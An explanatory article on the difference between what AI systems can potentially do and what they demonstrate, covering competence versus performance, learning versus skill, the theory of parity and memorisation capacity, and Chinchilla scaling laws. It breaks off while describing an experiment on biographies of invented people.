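# Potential and realised capability in AI systems, and what learning and experience add

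## What potential and realised capability mean

An AI system's capability is what it can do. Researchers usually estimate it by testing the system, for example by measuring the share of mathematics problems it solves or programming tasks it completes. A score records what the system did under one set of conditions. It does not show whether the same system would have done better with different instructions or more time, or what it could do after further training. An AI system's "potential" can refer to either of these, and they require different evidence. Much of that evidence now comes from language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from very large collections of it.

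A student who knows the material can still fail an exam out of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare this to language models, which can also fail at tasks they are capable of, though for less human reasons. An early language model asked for an immediate answer to a question that needs several steps of reasoning will often get it wrong. If the same model is told to think step by step, it writes out the intermediate steps and succeeds much more often. This helps because there are many sequential problems that a Transformer, the usual network design, cannot solve in a single pass, and each step the model writes down gives it another pass with more to build on.

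A score can also overstate capability. A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the material, and a giant lookup table of sums would get every sum in the table right without being able to add.

### Three levels

These cases involve three things. *Capacity to learn* is what a system could learn to do, given suitable data, feedback and time. *Acquired ability* is what it has already learned to do, whether or not it does so in a given test. *Performance* is what it does with a specified prompt (the instructions and text it receives), tools, time and memory.

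A nervous student and a student who never opened the book may get the same mark. A teacher might say both have the potential to do better, but the first needs a calmer room and the second needs a term of teaching. *Potential capability* can likewise mean either what an AI system could do under better conditions or what it could do after further learning. *Realised capability* is the part of a system's acquired ability that it demonstrates under stated conditions, so it can rise without further learning.

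### Aristotle, Chomsky and Turing

Aristotle drew this distinction in *De Anima* II.5, where he observes that we call people knowers in more than one sense. Any human being is a potential knower, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a potential knower in a different sense, because they can bring that knowledge to mind at will if nothing outside prevents it. Someone who is now recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the full sense. A person needs instruction to acquire the knowledge, but after that needs only an occasion to use it. The condition that nothing outside prevents its use applies to a nervous student and also to a badly prompted model.

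In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence and performance in language. As Millière (2024) summarises it in *Language Models as Models of Language*, competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge in real speech, where limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue interfere. Competence in this sense is close to acquired ability. Chomsky attributes the capacity to learn a language to an innate faculty ("universal grammar") that narrows the range of languages a child has to consider. Linguists still disagree about how closely performance reflects competence. Those in Chomsky's tradition hold that speech is a poor guide to the grammar behind it, while other schools expect the two to be close enough that a learner or a researcher could infer one from the other. The same question arises in testing machines,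 because the wider the gap one expects between competence and performance, the less one can infer about competence from a test score.

Alan Turing was interested in the boundary between capacity and ability. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to write one that imitates an adult's. He traced the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the child machine would need little built-in mechanism and have plenty of blank space to fill. Present language models start out nearly blank and learn almost everything from data, though from far more text than any child encounters.

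### Definitions of intelligence that separate learning from skill

Many later definitions described the abilities of Turing's adult machine but left out the child machine's ability to learn. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence was similar. Eric Drexler objected to this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report. He points out that people call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Definitions based on an expert's competence tend to assume that the child's ability to learn comes with it.

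A system can be intelligent without continuing to learn. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still produce brilliant solutions, and we would still recognise the intelligence. Companies routinely train an AI system and then release a fixed version, which works without learning further. Drexler adds that many copies of a system can gather experience in parallel, a developer can pool it, and every copy can then download the result, whereas a person has to study. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler called learning and competence "dissociable components of intelligence", partly to show that a very capable system could be stable and predictable, because nothing forces it to change while it works.

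François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence in terms of potential, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what is built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised on. If two systems start with similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks their designers didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet doesn't define intelligence as skill itself because developers can reach a high score on almost any task known in advance by adding enough hand-coded knowledge or training data, and the score is then weak evidence of the system's ability to learn.

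Chollet's formal version matches the three levels fairly well. An "intelligent system" encounters a series of situations from a task, receives feedback, and produces a "skill program", a frozen piece of software for that task. For a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. An evaluation then runs the frozen program on new situations. The score from one evaluation is performance. The average over all possible evaluations, which Chollet calls skill, is close to acquired ability, and it is a property of the program. Task-specific potential is a property of the intelligent system. He defines it as the skill of the best program the system could produce after an optimal curriculum, meaning the best possible sequence of practice and feedback. This is potential capability in the sense of further learning. Nobody can try every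 curriculum, so the best result so far is only a lower bound on this potential.

Some practice gives away nearly the whole answer and some gives away little. Chollet expresses this as generalization difficulty:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Here Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations. H(Sol) is the length of Sol, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol given TrainSol. The difficulty is zero if the practice solution works unchanged in the evaluation, and near one if almost all of the solution still has to be written. The formula defines difficulty, but testers can't use it to calculate a value in general because no general method exists for computing H.

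Two systems with the same capacity to learn can differ in *sample efficiency*, the improvement per example or trial. Both might reach the same skill after the best possible teaching, but one might need only a hundredth of the examples. Neither capacity to learn nor sample efficiency has a single value that holds for every task. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows mathematically that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Human ability also depends on the task. People find near-optimal routes through a small set of points on a map almost effortlessly, but when asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet also disagrees with Turing about starting with a blank machine. He thinks infants learn quickly because they begin with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space,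 so a machine without them would start at a disadvantage.

Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the term. That seems a fair complaint about the word "intelligence", but it does not affect the difference between learning and skill.

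Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view from building language models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) had set the wrong target. He said that a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard of a system that can do every job, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. The superintelligence he had in mind resembles an extremely able and eager fifteen-year-old who does not know very much yet. It would start work as a programmer or a doctor and learn the job by trial and error, with deployment as part of its education.

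Sutskever also used two students to explain why models could do well on tests but disappoint in real work. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models of the time were like the first, only more so. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and whether a model's early training might play the same part. Sutskever replied that the student has "it". The analogy illustrates how equal performance can hide unequal capacity to learn, but it isn't evidence that models are like the first student.

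### Fair tests of machines

Chaz Firestone's 2020 paper *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applied Chomsky's distinction to the testing of machines. By then, machine-learning systems were close to human accuracy in many domains, but they also failed in ways that no person would. Firestone asked whether such failures come from a difference in underlying capacity or from superficial constraints on showing it. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, which equalise those constraints for humans and machines.

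A dispute over grammar shows how much preparation for a task can matter. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples into the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test.

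Sometimes a test requires an ability beyond the one it is meant to measure. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests both its sensitivity to grammar and its ability to make explicit judgements about it. Hu and Frank (2024) compared this with a more direct method, reading the probabilities a model assigns to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often scored better with the direct method. In other cases, the model needs more computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers, without writing anything down. One test sentence described someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more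 rounds.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction: they suspect that a high score doesn't reflect real capability, but take a low score at face value. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner describes a related bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, a researcher with this bias might demand near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with a grasp of syntax, but dismiss human errors on the same sentences as mere slips.

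However, a model's defenders can explain away any failure. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as completing a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models of that period did badly without a tool for running code. They may well be right, and removing the suspected obstacle and rerunning the test would help settle it. Failures are evidence, as successes are, though further testing can overturn the conclusions drawn from either. An excuse that can't be tested this way should carry little weight.

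### Whether "competence" means anything for a model

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They leave knowledge out of these definitions in reply to the objection that the distinction depends on a notion of knowledge that properly applies only to humans. A claim of competence is then about which computations the network can carry out, and it implies predictions about conditions that nobody has tried yet. This also addresses a related objection that a sceptic may raise, that a model has nothing behind its behaviour and that calling the better of its outputs to two different prompts its "competence" adds no fact.

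Researchers can occasionally examine a network's computation directly. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. The network first memorised its training examples. It then formed a circuit, a set of components that carries out a general method of adding, but the memorised answers still interfered when it met new sums. Its test results improved only after further training had removed those answers. Examining the network's internals showed that, between the circuit's formation and that improvement, the test results understated what the network could compute.

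This answers the sceptic well for a toy network, but much less well for a large commercial model. Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that researchers can find a circuit that contributes little to what a model does. Millière also qualifies the comparison with people. Human errors often have passing causes that an experimenter can control for, and he thinks a badly chosen test is not quite the same. He sees a closer match in cases like the adding network, where several circuits compete to control the output.

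To be useful, a claim of hidden ability must also specify the "ideal conditions" and give some reason to think that they don't supply the ability themselves. Otherwise the conditions could include the worked answer, and every model would count as competent at everything.

### Where experience enters a language model

A model's *parameters*, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The result is a *base model*. Sutskever told Patel that the great strengths of pretraining are that there is so much material and that nobody has to think hard about which material to choose.

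*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. In the simplest form, as Sutskever describes it, the model receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps, and submits a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until it has submitted a solution. Developers also have to choose the problems, and Sutskever suspected that they often take inspiration, without quite intending to, from the tests on which they want a new model to look good. If so, some test scores reflect practice aimed at those tests, which is the problem Chollet had described.

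The parameters usually stay fixed once a company releases a model. Experience can still affect the model through its *context*, the text available to it while it works: the prompt, any documents, and its own output so far. *In-context learning* is improvement from this text without any change to the parameters, as when Lampinen's models did better after a few examples. The context is lost afterwards unless something stores it.

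That is one job of the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model, one that can act as well as write, as a language model plus a harness. The harness also builds each prompt, processes the answer and keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing going without a person at each step. A test of such an agent tests the model and harness together, so two teams can get different results from the same model with different harnesses.

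### The two ways a system can improve

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents get better over a series of professional assignments, expresses learning of every kind with one update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and s for what the system stores outside them, which in an agent means notes, skills, tools and anything else it saves. The experience e can include training examples, records of actions and their results, and any rewards or feedback. The learning procedure U takes the parameters, the stored material and the new experience and produces the next version of the system. The subscript n counts updates.

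Suppose an agent sends a date to an accounting program in the wrong format and gets an error message. The failed call and the message are part of e. The harness might save a note with the correct format. This changes s but not θ, so the rule reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), where s′ is the stored material with the note added. Alternatively, the developer might collect thousands of such records and train the model on them, which changes θ. A system can also do both.

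Either route can go wrong. Learning in the parameters needs no note to look up, but the same parameters serve many tasks. Research in 1989 showed that successive rounds of training on shared weights could overwrite what a network had learned before, a problem now called *catastrophic forgetting*. A stored note leaves the parameters unchanged, but it helps only if the harness puts the right note back into the context at the right moment and the model can use it. *Continual learning* is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without loss of what was learned before, and it can take either route. In-context learning within a single session counts as a lasting update only once something from the session is kept in s or θ.

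Under this rule, Drexler's separation of learning from competence needs qualifying. A released model with fixed parameters is the stable software object he described. But when it runs in a harness that keeps notes from one task to the next, the whole system changes as it works, even though the model does not.

Performance depends on θ, s and the conditions of the test, such as the prompt and the time allowed. If a score rises when only the test conditions change, and the new conditions do not supply the answer, the system already had the ability. If the score rises after a change to θ or s, the system may have learned something new, or it may have become better at showing something it could already do, since a little fine-tuning can act much like a better prompt. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an experiment meant to show new learning needs other evidence to rule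 out the second.

The capacity to learn depends on U, on the starting values of θ and s, and on all the sequences of experience that could follow, so the rule has no separate symbol for it. This capacity can also change. A model gains the ability to learn in context through pretraining, and an agent that rewrites its own procedure for taking notes changes how it will learn from the next task.

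## What theory says about capacity, data and learnability

Theorists can study what a network is capable of without training it, by asking what it could compute or store if every parameter had the best possible value. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, guided only by the available data, and often doesn't reach those values. The gap between what a network could do and what it learns to do can be wide even on a very simple task.

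### A function that transformers can represent but rarely learn

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1011 has odd parity, and changing any one of its digits makes the parity even. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a string. As *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity if its attention can only pick out one position at a time. Attention in real transformers takes a weighted average over all positions. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak worked out by hand parameters that let such a transformer compute parity, but they could not get training to find them.

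Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of positions at which flipping one digit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any digit always changes the answer. The average sensitivity of the majority function, which asks whether more than half the digits are 1s, grows only as the square root of n. A function that reports the first digit has an average sensitivity of 1.

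When attention averages over a long string of n digits, each digit contributes roughly 1/n of the result, so flipping one barely changes the average. To compute parity, the network has to reverse its answer in response to that tiny change. It can do so through layer normalisation, which divides a set of internal signals by their spread. If the signals are nearly equal, the division greatly magnifies the small differences between them. But this works only while the signals stay nearly equal, and a slight change to the parameters drives them further apart.

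Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness. They shift all the parameters by a small random amount and take the average squared change in the network's output. For a network that answers +1 or −1, they prove that as strings get longer,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / n − a correction that shrinks as the network gets wider.

For parity, the ratio is 1 however small the shift, which is as bad as if the output had collapsed to 0, halfway between the two answers. For the majority and first-digit functions, the ratio falls towards zero, so the bound places no real constraint on them. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error, so it gets little guidance towards a solution when all the nearby parameter settings fail.

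The experiments fit this account. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first digit and the mean, with strings of 4 to 30 digits and ten random starts for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In successful parity runs on 25 digits, the error dropped suddenly just as the sharpness jumped. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to converge, so these results show what a solution looks like, not how often training finds one.

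Another of their experiments varied the amount of training data. They generated random functions of ten binary digits and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the networks behaved like a less sensitive function than the true one, and more so when they had seen fewer examples. Networks trained on all 1,024 strings could fit the true function, so they had the capacity to represent it. Many functions fit the partial data, and training favoured the less sensitive ones.

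Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily and can extend it to longer strings. Other functions share parity's linear growth in sensitivity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds it for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another.

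### What written steps add

A person would probably work out parity with a running tally. The tally for 1011 is odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current digit, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out this tally, and sharpness stayed low even at around 300 digits. The training data contained the correct tally at every position, so the network had more informative experience as well as an easier function to learn.

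For some other problems, written steps also enlarge what a transformer can compute at all, because each one gives it another pass through its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps:

- With no written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. This probably excludes deciding whether two points in a network are connected.
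- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, it gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- If the number of steps is proportional to the length, it can imitate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols in order and keeps track of one of a fixed number of states.
- If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

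In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each step the machine takes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps. Several of the limits on what a transformer can do without written steps rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified normalisation, and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text.

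Parity is already in TC⁰, so a theory based only on what a transformer can represent would predict no difficulty with it. Hahn and Rofin point out that such a theory cannot explain why a tally helps so much. Written steps can make new problems solvable, as with connectivity, or make an existing solution easier to learn. In either case, the theorems establish only that suitable parameters exist, and a model still has to learn which steps to write.

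### How much a network stores

Knowledge is easier to count than computation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models on their short biographies. Because they chose the facts at random, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify, and a university was one of 300, which takes about 8. Apart from the name, the facts about each person came to 47.6 bits. Including names, a million people amount to about 55 million bits.

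They then estimated how many of those bits a model had stored, from the probabilities it gave to the exact names, dates and places. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This was true of networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow. Models still stored about 2 bits per parameter when each parameter was rounded from 16 bits to 8, but only 0.7 when it was rounded to 4. An exposure means one encounter with the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large collection of text could include a thousand exposures to a famous date.

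With only 100 exposures, the best figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A network of the same size had the same capacity but had realised about half of it.

Other text in the training data could reduce that share much further. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, who each appeared so rarely that the network learned almost nothing about them. The table converts the ratios they report into approximate figures.

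| Exposures to each useful fact | Other text in training | Useful bits per parameter | Share of the 2-bit maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 100% |
| 100 | none | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7/8 junk | 0.8 | 40% |
| 300 | 7/8 junk | 0.3 | 17% |
| 100 | 7/8 junk | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 25% |
| 300 | 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 1 | 50% |

The junk slowed down the learning of everything else. It did not fill up the network, which retained hardly any of it. Putting a special symbol at the start of each useful biography, much as a web address identifies an encyclopedia article, recovered most of the loss, even without any explanation of what the symbol meant. When the junk was replaced with text that repeated facts about just 1,000 people, that text did no harm.

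Differences between architectures also depended on the number of exposures. After 1,000 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral architectures stored about as much as a modernised GPT-2. After 100, they stored up to 1.3 times less, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced most of this gap to one component that takes longer to train. The architectures had nearly the same capacity but different sample efficiency, so a test after 100 exposures alone would have made GPT-2's capacity look larger.

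Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can memorise. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), each token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits of information and has no pattern, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They measured memorisation by how many bits the model's predictions saved when encoding the strings. As they added strings to the training data, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

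The amount stored also depended on how often the model saw each string. One model stored nearly the same total from most of the datasets, but only about 80% and 55% of that total from the two largest. Each run had a fixed number of training steps, so with eight million strings, the model saw each one only about 250 times. Morris and colleagues expected these totals to keep rising with longer training. They also described all their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

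The 2-bit and 3.6-bit estimates come from different material and different ways of counting, so they need not agree. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits, which may be too narrow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows Morris's approach with random labels, measured about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of transformers. It describes each maximum as the storage achieved on the datasets tried, not as an upper limit for the architecture. Storage seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter varies with the set-up.

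Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store real-world knowledge are uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, but this relies on their guess that those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates concern different collections and different amounts of exposure.

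When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text instead of random strings, models with small datasets mostly memorised particular passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, it memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to store patterns that many passages share. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Capacity here is measured in bits stored, and whether a model can recall a stored fact when asked depends on how the fact was presented in training.

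### A law with separate terms for capacity and experience

Developers of large models have to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a bigger network. They suggested that a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the largest models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

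Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss. Loss is the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They fitted this formula to the results:

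L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the capacity term, the extra loss that a network with N parameters would have even after perfect training. B/D^β is the experience term, the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is

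1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99.

Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same total computation. Its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

A loss of 1.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens, and 1.94 to choosing among 6.9. Gopher's capacity term is smaller, so by this formula it had more potential. With unlimited fresh text, its loss would approach 1.74, and Chinchilla's would approach 1.77. Chinchilla predicted text better because it had realised more of its smaller capacity. To match it, Gopher would have needed about 750 billion tokens, two and a half times as many as it was trained on.

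The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original figures, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the second problem. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

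| | Gopher, published constants | Chinchilla, published constants | Gopher, refit | Chinchilla, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Capacity term | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Experience term | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla still comes out ahead, but its lead shrinks by about half, as does the loss that the formula attributes to Gopher's lack of training data. Much of the loss that had looked like missing experience is now part of E, which no amount of training could remove. The exact split is uncertain because the refitted B has a standard error of about 1,300.

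The correction resolved a puzzle in the original paper. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% larger and cuts its training text by 1%, which leaves the total computation almost unchanged. The capacity term falls by about α% and the experience term rises by about β%. The best division of the budget is therefore where

α × (capacity term) = β × (experience term).

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. These constants suggest about 70 tokens per parameter at this scale, but Hoffmann's team used 20, based on two other methods. The refitted constants make the two sides nearly equal, at 0.028 and 0.027, and all three methods then agree on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original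 analysis in several ways and concluded that its practical advice still holds.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least compute, but a model can keep learning beyond that point. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers deliberately train some small models far past this ratio because small models cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. If the refitted constants applied to Meta's data, which is doubtful, the model's capacity term would be about 0.17 and its experience term about 0.03. It would then gain little from more of the same text and a good deal from being larger.

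### When text is scarcer than computing power

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. A developer may have enough computing power for such a model but not enough text. In the formula, D then stops growing. As N continues to rise, the capacity term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β, a floor that extra parameters cannot lower.

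How soon that floor matters depends on the constants used. For the 300 billion tokens Gopher trained on, the published constants give a floor of 1.941, slightly above Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937, so no network of any size could match Chinchilla on that much text. The refit gives a floor of 1.949 and a predicted loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, so a network of about 2 trillion parameters could match it. Both calculations extend the formula well beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 16 billion parameters.

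The formula also assumes that no text is repeated. In the experiments behind it, training mostly covered less than one pass through the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues left repeated passes to later work. In that setting, a model that sees more text also trains for longer, so the experience term combines the effects of too small a sample of the language and too few training steps. Repeating text adds steps without enlarging the sample. Because the formula has a single number for both effects, it cannot predict how much repetition would help.

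Repetition can help models store facts a great deal. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models for 1,000 passes over a single fixed biography of each person, the models stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. They stored slightly more from 25 passes over 40 different rewritings by another language model, apparently because they did not waste space memorising sentence structure. A developer short of text could therefore get more out of existing facts by having a model rewrite them, though this adds no new facts and sometimes introduces false ones.

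It is less clear whether repetition also improves general prediction. Results from Morris and colleagues (2025) give reason for caution, because their models mostly memorised when the dataset was small relative to model capacity and generalised better when it was large. A bigger network trained on the same limited text can memorise more of it.

The quality of the text matters as well as the quantity. Bi and colleagues (2024), whom Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. An informative sentence and a useless one of the same length add equally to D, but in the junk experiment the difference between them changed how much a model stored by a factor of twenty.

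### From loss and proofs to a particular model

A lower loss usually goes with better abilities, but the size of the drop doesn't predict how much each ability will improve. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Some of these reversals may be noise, since a handful of questions can shift the score in one subject by a few points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 14 points higher than Gopher when neither had examples in the prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, both scored 81.8%.

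One reason, according to Allen-Zhu and Li, is that loss is averaged over every token, including stock phrases that carry no knowledge. A model can lower its average loss by getting much better at easy text while getting slightly worse at hard text, or by improving at reasoning but not at recalling facts. The "capacity" and "experience" in the scaling law are also averages over a whole body of text, so they do not show whether a model that fails at formal logic lacks parameters or suitable examples.

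Proofs about idealised networks have a different weakness, since they often concern inputs of unlimited length. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters will almost surely fail to compute parity once strings are long enough. The argument is that on long inputs, nearly every transformer has some strings for which flipping a single digit never changes the answer, whereas flipping any digit changes parity. The same result applies to the function that reports the first digit, because flipping that digit always changes the answer, yet in experiments transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths.

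Hahn and Rofin's bound likewise describes the limit of very long strings and does not give the length at which a particular network should begin to fail. They proved it for encoders, which read a whole input at once, and left open whether it holds for decoders, the design behind most chatbots, in which each position can draw only on earlier text. The bound also concerns the surroundings of a solution, not the route training takes to reach it. Their own networks sometimes learned parity on 25 digits, so a language model's failure on a string of that length could reflect its training data or the way it had to answer, and the theorem cannot be used to determine which.

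## Training experiments on learning from text

Researchers can separate the effects of training data from those of the network by controlling all the text a model is trained on. If they train two copies of a network on different texts about the same facts, and only one can then answer questions about those facts, the texts caused the difference.

### Biographies of invented people

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li studied whether a model can use what it has stored, a year before they measured how much it can store. They invented 100,000 people and gave each the same five kinds of random facts as in the later work, plus a work city, which was always that of the employer's headquarters. Each person got one six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order and the name only in the first sentence. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to describe her childhood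 in Princeton, her communications degree at MIT and her job at Meta in Menlo Park.

The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a network with 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies, with 540 passes over the text.
2. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. They asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The network had read these people's biographies but had seen no questions about them.

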